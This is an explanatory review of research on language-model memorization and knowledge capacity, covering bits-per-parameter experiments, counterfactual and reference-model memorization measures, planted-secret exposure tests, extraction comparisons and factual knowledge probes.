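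Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the bits they count must fit in the model's weights. Their proof extends the counting argument for coin tosses to facts. It shows that the total saving, averaged over the random choice of dataset, can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible weight settings. A model with 8-bit parameters therefore can't score above 8 bits per parameter.

They also built a more abstract dataset in which people have numbered IDs instead of universities and employers. Each person has K attributes, and each attribute's value consists of C pieces. Each piece comes from that attribute's own list of D strings, which are L tokens long and use a vocabulary of T tokens. For a model that makes no errors, and leaving out small terms, the bound is

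log₂(number of weight settings) ≥ N log₂(N₀/N) + N K C log₂ D + K D log₂(T^L / D)

The first term covers which names occur, and the second covers which value each person has. The third covers the lists of possible values, since a model must learn what the possible strings are before it can pick among them. For the ordinary biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li leave out the third term, as if the model already knew the university names. This hardly changes the total, because even at 100 bits per name, 300 university names take 30,000 bits, compared with 55 million for the facts about a million people. Lists of long random strings can add substantially more, since 10,000 strings of 50 tokens each, from a vocabulary of 40,000, take about 7.5 million bits.

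### Two bits after a thousand exposures

The main experiments trained slightly modernized GPT-2 models, with 1 million to 500 million parameters, from scratch on biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made little difference, except that models with a single layer stored slightly less. When a dataset contained no more than 1.8 bits for each of a model's parameters, the model learned it almost perfectly. A model would therefore need about 30 million parameters to recall nearly everything about the million people.

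The peak was also at least 2 bits per parameter on the abstract dataset, across every setting tested. Allen-Zhu and Li varied the number of attributes and the number of pieces per value from 1 to 50, the number of options from 10 to 10,000, the length of the strings from 1 to 50 tokens, and the vocabulary from 20 to 40,000. This is good evidence that the figure doesn't depend on something peculiar to the biographies. The evidence is weaker for the largest datasets, because from 2 million people upward they trained only one size of model per dataset at 1,000 exposures, a size chosen to be close to the expected limit. The run on 10 million people took 64 Nvidia A100 processors eight and a half days.

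The figure of 2 bits per parameter is well below the 3.5 to 3.8 that Morris and colleagues measured on random sequences. It also depends on which parameters are counted. Allen-Zhu and Li exclude those that represent tokens the biographies never use, and these tokens make up most of GPT-2's vocabulary. They therefore count the smallest standard GPT-2 as having 88 million parameters instead of 124 million. Counting all 124 million would lower the figure to about 1.4 bits.

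With 100 exposures to each fact instead of 1,000, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter, roughly half as much. An exposure is one occurrence of a fact in training, so a single pass through the data can include many exposures to the same fact. A widely known fact, for example, may occur a thousand times in one pass over Wikipedia. A fact that occurs only 100 times in all of a model's training is closer to the 1-bit case. The researchers wrote 50 sentence templates for each attribute and picked new templates and a new order for every exposure. This allows about 11 trillion different biographies per person, so a model could train on the same birthday a thousand times and rarely on the same text twice.

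Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The comparison is loose because they did not measure how much knowledge those sources contain. They put the sources at about 20 billion words and believe these hold fewer than 14 billion bits, or under 0.7 bits per word. The largest model in their experiments also had only one-fourteenth as many parameters as the model they extrapolate to.

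### Facts the model can use

To find out whether a model can use the facts it has stored, Allen-Zhu and Li tested each model in two ways. First they gave it the opening of a training sentence, such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on", and checked the continuation. Then they trained a small LoRA adapter on questions and answers about half of the people and asked the model about the other half. The adapter's training data contained nothing about the second half, so the model could answer only from what it had stored during the original training. The models could also use most of their stored facts to answer these questions. Total accuracy dropped only in models at the limit of their capacity, by a factor of about 1.2.

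Models need to see facts in varied wording to be able to use them. In another version of the dataset, each person had one fixed biography that the model saw 1,000 times. The capacity ratio was only slightly below 2, but the same two researchers had earlier found that models trained this way could answer almost no questions about the facts they recited. Two models can therefore store nearly the same number of bits per parameter even if only one of them can answer questions about the facts.

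Fixed biographies also contain information that the capacity ratio doesn't count. Choosing one of 50 templates for each of six sentences, and an order for the sentences, takes about 43 bits per person, nearly as many as the attributes. A model can lower its training loss by storing these choices. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the slight drop in capacity to memorized sentence structure, but their measure doesn't show how much of it the models stored. If a model had stored all of it for a million people along with the facts, it would have held about 3.5 bits per parameter. The 2 bits per parameter count only stored facts, so the weights may hold more information in total.

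For a more realistic test, the researchers had the language model LLaMA2 write 40 versions of each biography, which came to 22 gigabytes of text for a million people. Models trained on this text again reached about 2 bits per parameter, so storing a biography written in forty versions doesn't take forty times the capacity. The figure was slightly lower than with templates, probably because LLaMA2 had added different irrelevant details to each version, and these took up some room.

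Presenting facts in more varied formats can sometimes lower accuracy sharply. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 35-million-parameter model learned about 15,000 invented people. Trained on biographies alone, it reached an accuracy of 83.8%. When the training data also presented the same facts as questions and answers, accuracy fell to 18.8%. The paper attributes the drop to competition between the two formats for limited capacity. But if its profiles carried about as many bits as those of Allen-Zhu and Li, the facts totaled roughly a million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the model could store 70 million. Insufficient training therefore seems a more likely cause than limited capacity.

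### Lower precision

Allen-Zhu and Li trained the models in 16-bit arithmetic, then rounded the finished weights to 8 bits each. They found no loss of capacity, even in models that stored 2 bits per parameter, a quarter of the 8-bit maximum. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

The 4-bit result leaves open whether 4-bit parameters can hold 2 bits of knowledge each. The counting argument allows up to 4, and the researchers rounded the weights only after training, with one software package. They suggest that a model trained at low precision from the start might keep more. Of the three precisions they tested, 8-bit weights store the most knowledge per bit of memory, about 0.25 bits, compared with 0.13 at 16 bits and 0.18 at 4 bits.

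### The same task with real facts

Lu, Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024). Each fact again consisted of a name, an attribute and a value, but they used real facts instead of invented ones. Most came from a commercial table of 10 million companies with 22 fields, such as founding date, legal representative and longitude, and the rest came from Wikidata, a public database.

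Lu and colleagues define capacity as the largest number of facts a model can be trained on and still recall about 95% of them exactly. In models of up to 500 million parameters, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters outside the token tables. A line fitted to small models also predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger. More passes through the data increased capacity until about 1,000 passes, the same number of exposures that Allen-Zhu and Li used. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could memorize almost nothing to this standard. Lu and colleagues estimate that storing all 15 billion facts in Wikidata with 100 passes would take a model with a trillion parameters, or about 67 parameters per fact.

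This can't be converted into bits per parameter. A company's type and its long registration number each count as one fact, even though the number contains far more information. The facts are also real, so nobody knows how many bits a model could have inferred.

Lu and colleagues show that models inferred some facts about companies they had never seen. They trained a model on one group of companies and asked it about others. For most attributes, it got at least some answers exactly right. A company's name may include its region, which suggests a longitude, and a fruit shop usually has less registered capital than an investment firm. The attributes models guessed best for unseen companies were also the ones they memorized best for companies in the training data.

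### Comparing designs

Because researchers know how many bits the biographies contain, they can use them to compare how well different kinds of network store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li compared several designs with their GPT-2. LLaMA and Mistral, two newer families of models, use a "gated" MLP, which multiplies two intermediate results. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative MLPs in each layer (32 here) and sends each token through only one or two. The table shows capacity per parameter, counting the parameters of all experts.

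| Design | After 1,000 exposures | After 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | about 2 bits | about 1 bit |
| LLaMA and Mistral | about the same as GPT-2 | lower by a factor of 1.3 |
| GPT-2 without MLPs | about the same as GPT-2 | lower by a factor of more than 1.5 |
| GPT-2 with 32 experts | lower by a factor of 1.3 | lower by a factor of 1.5 |

With enough training, most of the differences disappeared. Even a model with no MLPs reached about 2 bits per parameter, so attention layers can store facts too. The mixture-of-experts model lost little capacity, although it used only 8.8% of its parameters for any one token.

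Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, used the task to investigate why a new design worked. A looped model sends the text through the same layers several times, so it does more computation without more parameters. Their looped models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. One possible explanation was that looping lets each parameter store more. To test this, they trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters on biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, with 1,000 exposures. Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter.

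The advantage appeared in a different task, arithmetic with many nested steps that the model has to do without writing them out. On the longest problems, an ordinary three-layer model got 11% right, and a three-layer model that looped four times got 92%. An ordinary twelve-layer model, which does as much computation as the looped one, got 35%. Looping seems to help a model use its knowledge rather than store more of it. An ordinary benchmark score would not have distinguished between these two explanations.

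Allen-Zhu (2025), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, stopped at 100 exposures because the designs would have looked too similar after 1,000. He was testing Canon layers, a small addition that mixes the internal representations of the previous three tokens into each token's own. They raised the measured capacity of a LLaMA-style model by 10% to 15%, recovering about half of what was lost to the gated MLP, but did not raise that of GPT-2, which has a standard MLP. Once every design had Canon layers, models that replace attention with a running summary of fixed size stored about 40% more than transformers.

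As Allen-Zhu points out, these percentages describe how fast a model learns facts, and they may shrink or disappear with more training. They also vary between experiments. He reports that a transformer with 32 experts may acquire ten times less knowledge than an ordinary one after 100 exposures, whereas in the 2024 experiments the loss was a factor of 1.5. Learning speed still matters in practice because many facts are rare in real training data.

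### Facts that depend on one another

Apart from the work city, every attribute in the biographies is independent of the others, and every option is equally likely. This makes the bits countable, but it is also the main way the biographies differ from real knowledge. In real life, a person born in Ohio is more likely than others to attend a university there, so a model that has stored the birthplace needs fewer bits to store the university. Tests with independent attributes can't show whether models use such links.

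The company data suggest that models can sometimes use the relations between facts to store them more efficiently. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on two closely related attributes, such as a company's type and the code for that type, it recalled more than when it learned either attribute alone. But when the training data gave the same facts in both directions, from company to legal representative and from representative to company, the share of facts the model recalled fell by more than half. Adding reversed facts about different companies had about the same effect. The model seemed to store each fact twice, although the reversed facts follow from the originals. By contrast, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, found that symmetric relations let a transformer store more facts when it was trained on invented triples.

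The biographies also give every fact the same number of exposures, while real text mentions a few people often and most people rarely. According to *Cram Less to Fit More*, a model trained on more facts than it can hold recalls fewer of them than its capacity allows, and the shortfall is worse when some facts are much more frequent than others. Allen-Zhu and Li found a further loss of up to a factor of 20 when they mixed useless text into the training data. A model with 27 million parameters may be able to store a million biographies but learn far fewer of them from a realistic mixture of text.

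## Measuring memorization on real text

Someone who worries that a model has retained their emails or novel needs a measurement on the text the model trained on. Synthetic data also has a practical limitation. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) note in *Hubble* that controlled studies using it need many training runs, which restricts them to small models quite unlike commercial ones.

Because the entropy of real text is unknown, researchers estimate how well a model could have predicted a text without training on it, and subtract this from how well the trained model predicts it. They get the estimate from a second model, from copies of the same model trained without the text, from alternatives to a secret they planted in the training data, or from similar texts they held out of training. These methods sometimes give different results for the same model.

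### Comparing with a reference model

Morris and colleagues use a reference model, a second predictor that stands for what could be known about a text without storing it. They estimate the bits that a trained model has memorized of a text x as

max(0, log₂ p_trained(x) − log₂ p_reference(x))

where p is the probability each model gives the text. Someone who has only the reference model needs −log₂ p_reference(x) bits to record the text. Someone who has both models can use whichever gives the shorter code, and the formula is the difference between the two cases. If a passage takes 200 bits under the reference and 140 under the trained model, the trained model has memorized 60 bits of it. If the passage takes 230 bits under the trained model, that model is no help and the score is zero.

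Adding up the scores gives an estimate for a whole dataset. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independently drawn texts, this sum can't exceed what the model has memorized of the dataset as a whole. But the proof assumes that the reference is the true process that generated the data. With an imperfect reference, setting negative scores to zero can inflate the sum. If neither model has stored anything about a set of texts, and their codelengths differ only by chance with a standard deviation of 10 bits, the scores will average about 4 bits per text after the negative ones are set to zero. For a million texts, that adds up to about 4 million bits. Scoring texts that neither model trained on would reveal the error.

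For their experiments on text, Morris and colleagues cut pages from FineWeb, a large web dataset, into sequences of 64 tokens. FineWeb was already deduplicated, but 1% to 2% of the shortened sequences matched another one, so the researchers removed duplicates again. They trained models of several sizes on increasing amounts of this text and compared each with two reference models. One had the same number of parameters but had trained on the entire dataset. The other, which they call the oracle, was the model that predicted the evaluation text best, and it could be much larger than the trained model.

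Memorization rose and later fell because it was measured relative to the oracle. The total rose while a small model predicted its few training sequences better than the oracle did, and it peaked close to the capacity measured on random sequences.

The choice of reference can by itself make the score decline. The same-size reference was trained on the entire dataset, so as the training set approaches that size, the trained model and the reference become nearly the same model, and the score approaches zero regardless of how much they have stored. Both references were also trained on the texts they were supposed to predict without having stored them, so anything a reference had memorized was subtracted as if it could be inferred.

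The size of the reference model also affects the score. Suppose a passage takes 250 bits under a small model that has never seen it and 200 bits under a large one, and training on the passage brings the small model down to 190. The small model has then memorized 60 bits measured against a reference of its own size, but only 10 measured against the large one. If training had brought it down to 210, the scores would be 40 and zero. The large reference is closer to the informed observer in Brown and colleagues' definition, but using it underestimates how full the small model is, because the small model has to store things that the large one can infer.

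A reference model that captures too little causes the opposite error, making memorization look greater than it is. *TRAP* (2026) discusses fine-tuned models, which have been trained further on a particular task. The usual reference is the model before fine-tuning, which requires no extra training because it already exists. It accounts for grammar, common phrases and general knowledge, but not for anything the model learned about the task. A model that has learned the task well therefore appears to have memorized passages that weren't in its training data. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) also cautions that a model may assign text a higher probability than the reference does because it has learned reusable structure better. It adds that models with different tokenizers can't be compared token by token.

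Scores for single sequences are useful even if the total is uncertain. With large training sets, extraction worked no better on the training text than on held-out text. But when Morris and colleagues scored each sequence in a 20-million-parameter model trained on more text than it could hold, a few stood out. To find out what these had in common, they measured how rare each sequence's words were. For each word, they divided the size of the training set by the number of times the word occurs in it and took the logarithm, then averaged the results over the sequence. Among sequences with a positive memorization score, those with rarer words were memorized more.

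Of the twenty most memorized sequences, seventeen contained text in languages other than English, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The sequence with the rarest words was in Japanese. It had the third-highest score, and the model could reproduce it in full from its first token. This makes sense because the dataset is mostly English, so other training texts help little in predicting a Japanese sentence and the model has more bits left to store.

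### Training with and without a text

The most direct way to find out how well a model could have predicted a text without training on it is to retrain the model with that text left out. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) uses this comparison to define memorization for classifiers, which learn to assign labels. A learning algorithm has memorized an example's label if the trained model predicts the label correctly but a model trained without the example probably would not. Feldman argues that such memorization may be necessary for the best possible accuracy. Real datasets contain many rare and atypical cases, and a model that has seen only one or two examples of a kind has too little data to learn a rule for it.

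Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the definition to text:

mem(x) = (average of M(x) over models trained with x) − (average of M(x) over models trained without x)

M(x) is the model's accuracy on document x, the share of tokens it guesses correctly when given the true text before each one. A score of 0.5 means that accuracy is 50 percentage points higher for models trained on the document than for models that weren't. The score would be in bits if it used codelengths instead of accuracies.

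Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. About 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not, so the researchers could score every document using the same 400 models. If they had trained just two models that differed by one document, chance differences between training runs would have obscured that document's effect, and every document would have needed its own pair of models. Document rankings from separate groups of only 96 models agreed closely.

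Unusual text scored highest, such as tables, lists, passages in several languages and passages in capital letters. One announcement in capitals scored 0.65. News reports of particular events scored next highest, such as one about a Texas student's suspension from school, which scored 0.28. Articles about stock options, which a website had generated from a template, scored less than 0.04 because models that had not been trained on a particular article had been trained on many like it.

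These scores come from models trained for many more passes than usual. Each model had about 112 million parameters and went through its data 60 times, although overfitting began after about five passes. On the news dataset, the trained models correctly predicted 47.6% of the tokens in training documents and 31.1% in held-out ones, which implies an average score of about 0.17. Scores rose with the number of passes, so they can't be applied to a large model that sees most documents once.

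A text with many copies scores low even if the models have memorized it, because leaving out one copy leaves the others in the training data. Among about 38,000 news documents that had near-duplicates, the score's correlation with the number of near-duplicates was −0.39. Extraction gives the opposite result, since models reproduce frequently repeated text more often. Zhang and colleagues intended their measure to ignore common text because they were looking for rare information that might be private. But as a measure of storage, it misses what a model has stored from several copies. It also gives low scores to the hardest texts, which even the models trained on them could not predict.

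Which text counts as memorized therefore depends on how much researchers leave out of the training data. Even after the strictest deletions by Liu and colleagues, the retrained model could continue a list of American presidents from John Adams to Thomas Jefferson (1801–1809) and James Madison (1809–1817). It had presumably learned the dates from other texts. This comparison classes the list as not memorized, although the model must have stored the dates, since nobody can work them out.

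The other drawback of the retrained comparison is that it requires retraining the model for each passage. Tiwari and colleagues did this with GPT-2 for 50 passages from Wikipedia, and used the results to check their own test, the comparison with random beginnings, which needs no retraining. The two scores had a correlation of 0.71, and the tests rank passages in roughly the same order. But scores from the random-beginnings test flatten out for strongly memorized passages, probably because training on a passage makes its ending more probable after any beginning. Tiwari and colleagues therefore recommend their test for ranking passages, but not as a replacement for the retrained comparison.

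Researchers who do retrain must also decide when in training to compare the models. A model trained without a string gets better at predicting it for a while, then worse as it memorizes other strings. The counterfactual measure compares the two models' losses on the string after the same number of passes. The stricter measure of Ghosh and colleagues uses the lowest loss on the string that the model trained without it ever reaches. Suppose that model's loss falls to 1.0, then rises to 1.5 by the end of training, while the model trained with the string ends at 0.6. Ghosh and colleagues divide the difference in loss by the comparison loss, so the counterfactual score is 0.9/1.5, or 60%, and the stricter score is 0.4/1.0, or 40%. They prove that the stricter score is never higher than the counterfactual score, and that memorization never starts earlier under the stricter measure.

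In Ghosh and colleagues' Mistral-7B experiment, the counterfactual measure reversed the order of memorization found with a fixed threshold, as the stricter measure did. To avoid retraining the model for every string, they suggest using a held-out string of similar frequency as a stand-in. This works in their artificial languages, where equally frequent strings are about equally easy to learn, but it is harder to find an equally good stand-in for a paragraph of prose.

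### Planting a secret

Researchers who write a text themselves can make sure that nothing else in the training data helps a model predict it. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues planted random strings in ordinary training data and tested whether models stored them. One of these planted secrets was the sentence "The random number is 281265017". Any of a billion numbers could have been in that position, so the researchers ranked all billion by the probability the trained model gave them. They then computed a score that they call exposure:

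exposure score = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank of the planted secret)

|R| is the number of candidates. The score is unrelated to exposures in the sense of occurrences during training. For a billion candidates, log₂ |R| is 29.9, so a secret in first place scores 29.9 and one in thousandth place scores 19.9. A number that the model knows nothing about will probably end up somewhere in the middle, and its median score is 1.

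Carlini and colleagues planted the number in five megabytes of financial news and trained a network with about 600,000 parameters on the text. The planted number ranked first, with a codelength of 14.63 bits. The runner-up, which differed from it by one digit, had a codelength of 18.56 bits.

The exposure score and the codelength give different estimates of what this network stored. A model with no information about the number would give it a probability of one in a billion and need 29.9 bits to record it. This network gave it a probability of about 1 in 25,000, which saved about 15 bits. But a person willing to try all the candidates could recover the whole number from the network, all 29.9 bits. Always picking the most probable next digit would have failed, because the network gave 0 the highest probability as the opening digit. A high exposure score can therefore occur alongside a failed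 extraction, and codelength may understate what the weights contain.

Ranking every candidate is slow, or impossible if the secret consists of several random words. To avoid this, Carlini and colleagues score a sample of candidates, fit a smooth curve to their codelengths, and use the curve to estimate how many candidates would rank above the secret. The resulting exposure estimate can exceed the true maximum, log₂ |R|, if the planted secret is far more probable than anything in the sample.

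They used the method to test Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests ways to finish a sentence in an email. Its model was trained on the emails of millions of users. They planted phrases of random words among about a billion training sequences, repeating each phrase between 1 and 10,000 times. Phrases planted once had negligible scores. Even those planted 10,000 times scored only about 10, which puts them in the top thousandth of candidates but leaves them very hard to extract. By contrast, a small translation model completely memorized a number planted four times among 100,000 sentence pairs.

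A model can store a secret before it shows signs of overfitting. In one run on a small part of the financial news, the exposure score peaked when the loss on held-out text was lowest. The model was probably still learning general patterns at that point, and someone watching only the average loss would not have noticed that it had also stored the secret number.

Scores for different kinds of secret are hard to compare. A four-digit code can't score above 13.3, even if the model has memorized it perfectly. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which uses the score for planted codes in fine-tuning data, also notes that the values depend on the set of candidates. The score's advantage there is that it can reveal a slight rise in the rank of the true code even when the model never outputs it.

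To plant a secret, researchers have to control the training data, and they usually train an extra model. One run can test many secrets, so this takes much less compute than training hundreds of models. The main weakness is that a string of random digits is unlike most training text. Carlini and colleagues recommend highly unusual secrets for estimating the worst case and more natural ones for the average case. Neither kind measures how much of the ordinary text around it the model has stored.

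Wei and colleagues inserted more natural text into training data, on a much larger scale. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text, to which they added passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chats and test questions. For each model, they trained another on the same web text without the insertions. They inserted each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. All the insertions together made up 0.08% of the smaller dataset. In ordinary web data, a sentence that occurs often may also be simple, so it is hard to tell whether a model reproduces it because it is frequent or because it is simple. Random assignment removes this problem, and the texts inserted zero times show what the model can predict without having seen them.

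How well the models memorized a text depended on the number of copies, the total amount of training data, and when the copies appeared in training. With the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less when it trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. In 1-billion-parameter models, texts inserted only during the first quarter of training were not measurably memorized by the end, while those inserted during the last quarter were memorized better than texts spread over the whole run. A test on a finished model therefore measures what it has retained, which may be much less than it stored earlier in training.

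The results also depended on the test. After the 8-billion-parameter model had trained on 100 billion tokens, its loss was clearly lower on Wikipedia passages inserted four times than on passages it had not seen. A test of exact completion showed no difference until passages were inserted 16 times. After 16 copies of a biography, the same model could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt included the rest of the biography, but it did much worse if given only the person's name. Wei and colleagues therefore treat all their measurements as lower bounds on memorization.

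These insertions are mostly natural text, so nobody knows how many bits they contain. The experiment can show that a model has memorized something and how this changes with repetition, but it can't measure the total number of bits stored, as experiments with random digits can. Wei and colleagues have published the models and inserted texts, so other researchers can run new tests without paying for training.

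### Comparing training text with held-out text

For a model that somebody else trained, researchers have to find comparable texts that were not in the training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, using Wikipedia articles written after those data had been collected. Given the beginning of a passage, the model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of training passages and 1.84% of later ones. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore probably just predictable text.

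Cooper and colleagues also use such passages to test single texts. They score a number of non-training passages, called controls, in the same way as the text in question, and calculate

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (number of controls + 1)

With 999 controls, a text that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 0.001. If the controls are a fair match, a text that was not in the training data has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring that high. The test works with any method of extracting text from a model. Cooper and colleagues applied a similar comparison to the method of Schwarzschild and colleagues, which looks for a prompt shorter than the text that makes the model produce it. With Llama 2 13B, the method succeeded on a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson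 made in 2026, long after the model was trained. Success with a short prompt is therefore not enough to show memorization.

They argue that skeptics of extraction, including Liu and colleagues and Morris and colleagues, have also overreached. Extraction is still evidence of memorization even though a model can complete some unseen text, provided the training text is more probable than comparable unseen text. For Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token passages from books, the required probability was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. This is a codelength of about 70 to 90 bits, or less than 2 bits per token. A passage can pass this test and still be so improbable that nobody would ever see the model produce it.

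The test depends on how well the controls match the training text. Articles written after a certain date may differ from earlier ones in topic or style, and may be harder for a model to predict for that reason alone. A model may also have stored a passage even if extraction fails, so the number of passages that pass the test doesn't measure everything the model has memorized.

Tan and colleagues used the difference between training and held-out examples to estimate, in bits, whether two common ways of fine-tuning a model store different amounts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains directly on the correct answers. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each question, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The correct answer is used only to decide which answers to reward.

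The researchers trained the same kind of adapter both ways on 2,000 sums of three-digit numbers, with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the frozen model. They calculated how many bits the adapter saved on each answer compared with the frozen model. Savings on new sums come from learning the task, and savings on the training sums come from learning the task and from storing particular answers. So they subtracted one from the other:

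G = (total bits saved on the training answers) − (total bits saved on an equal number of held-out answers)

G could differ from zero simply because one set of sums happened to be easier to improve on. To check for this, Tan and colleagues trained control adapters on 2,000 other sums and calculated G for them with the same two sets. The control adapters had learned to add but had seen neither set, so their G measures the difference in difficulty. The averages over three runs were:

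| Training method | G | G of the controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 215 bits | 22 bits | about 193 bits |
| GRPO | 113 bits | 55 bits | about 57 bits |

Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both raised accuracy on new sums from 77% to about 94%, but supervised fine-tuning made the model store roughly three times as much about its training examples. The ratio is approximate because the controls for supervised fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 36 bits across runs. Without the controls, the estimate for GRPO would have been twice as high.

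Both amounts are tiny compared with the adapter's capacity. It had 2.2 million parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter it could have held more than 20,000 times as much as supervised fine-tuning stored. By the strict definition, even the 193 bits are not memorization, because an observer who can add could infer every answer. The model gained those bits from seeing the training sums and would not have gained them from seeing other sums.

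Tan and colleagues therefore also planted secrets that no observer could infer. In their second task, the model read a short personnel record and answered a question about it, such as what a user's ID is. They added some questions about codes that were not in the record, so the adapter could answer only if it had stored the code. A random two-digit code contains 6.6 bits and a random eight-digit one 26.4 bits.

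With supervised fine-tuning, the adapter stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of those in the eight-digit codes. It stored 4.5 bits of an eight-digit code that appeared once in the training set, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared sixteen times. (Training went through the set three times, so the adapter saw each code three times as often as these counts indicate.) In total, it stored about 570 bits of the 36 eight-digit codes, roughly three times as much as it stored for 2,000 sums.

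GRPO stored none of the codes, although it reached the same perfect accuracy on the ordinary questions. The model never produced the right eight-digit code by chance, so training never rewarded it. For each two-digit code that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model produced 1,536 answers, and at most 10 were right. The average codelength of these codes fell only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, still above the 6.6 bits of a random guess. GRPO did store something on the sums, probably because the model often produced the right answer by itself and training rewarded it each time. Tan and colleagues tested one small model on two artificial tasks, and expect that GRPO would store more if the model often produced the secret by chance.

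## Measuring capacity with real facts that cannot be guessed

Most of the methods so far require control over a model's training data or access to its probabilities. Companies that sell the largest models often provide neither, but anyone can ask those models for arbitrary facts, such as the year a small museum opened. Researchers can therefore test finished models of any size on facts the models learned from ordinary text. It is hard, however, to find facts that a model can't guess, and then to convert the percentage of right answers into an amount of storage.

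### Answering without documents

In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) trained Google's T5 models to answer questions without the document search that most question-answering systems used at the time, so the models had to rely on what their parameters held. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz websites, a model with 220 million parameters got 29.1% right and one with 11 billion got 50.1%.

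Like the LLaMA scores on world knowledge, these percentages don't measure capacity. When Roberts and colleagues gave the 11-billion-parameter model extra practice at filling in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, its score rose to 60.5% with no added parameters. Automatic marking caused further errors. They reread 150 answers that the marking program had rejected on another set of questions and found that only 62% were wrong. Correcting for this raised the model's score on that set from a little over a third to 57.8%.

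### Right answers from guessing

The opposite error, crediting a model with facts it hasn't stored, is harder to spot. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test that turns database entries into sentences with a missing word, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___". Google's BERT model correctly fills in "French". But Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) point out in *E-BERT* that Jean is a typical French name, so BERT could have guessed the answer from it. For Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, BERT fills in "Italian".

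To see how much such guesses raised BERT's score, Poerner and colleagues removed questions that a name helps to answer. They started with those in which the name contains the answer, such as who makes the Apple Watch. These were 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. Next they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name suggests, and removed the question if the right answer was among its top three. BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second.

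A control suggests that the remaining questions were not simply harder. The researchers also tested a version of BERT that replaced the spelling of each name with a code for that person or thing, learned from Wikipedia. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. The filter can still remove too much, because a model may have stored Jean Marais's native language even though it could also have guessed it.

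A model can also guess from the question alone. In LAMA, always giving the most common answer to each kind of question would score 22% on average. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), Cao, Lin and colleagues built a second test with the same 41 kinds of fact but made every answer to a given kind of question equally common. On this test, always giving the same answer to each kind of question scores under 2%. The larger version of BERT scored 30.4% on LAMA and 16.5% on the new test. It gave its most frequent answers about as often on both tests.

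Rewording a question could raise the score for the wrong reason. When Cao and colleagues tested BERT on where people had worked, it got 11% right with "x used to work in y" and 40% with "x was born in y". The second prompt is about birthplace, but BERT's usual completions of it happened to match the common answers in the test. Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT was mostly guessing. Their figures are still consistent with some knowledge, since 16.5% is well above what a constant guess would score on the evenly spread test.

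### Obscure facts in seven tiers

Li (2026) designed the questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* to be hard to answer by guessing. The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, but about 82% of its candidates fell into the two easiest tiers, regardless of the difficulty Li requested. Li therefore took facts for the harder tiers from Wikidata and from databases of computer scientists.

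Six "landmark" models determine the tiers. Each question goes in the tier of the smallest landmark model that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier holds the questions that none of them can answer.

| Tier | Landmark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | The capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | The composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | The year Hunan Normal University was founded |
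| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | The year Lawrence Heritage State Park was founded |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | The year Eliot, Maine was founded |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | The year the Museu da Misericórdia was founded |
| 7 | None | The body of water the Bolshaya Khopa flows into |

Li dropped questions whose answers follow from a rule, such as arithmetic on years, because they don't test storage. He also dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a smaller landmark model answered them correctly and a larger one didn't, which often means that the question is ambiguous. Questions about places and institutions include an identifying detail, since "Putnam" could be a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. Questions about computer scientists ask for a paper, system, institution or co-author as well as the person's field, because a model could guess a popular field.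 A model that names only the field still gets half a point. A later check for shared names and other defects removed 89 more questions and left 1,311.

### From accuracy to size

Li tested 93 open models, whose sizes are public and range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. He averaged each model's scores on the seven tiers and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

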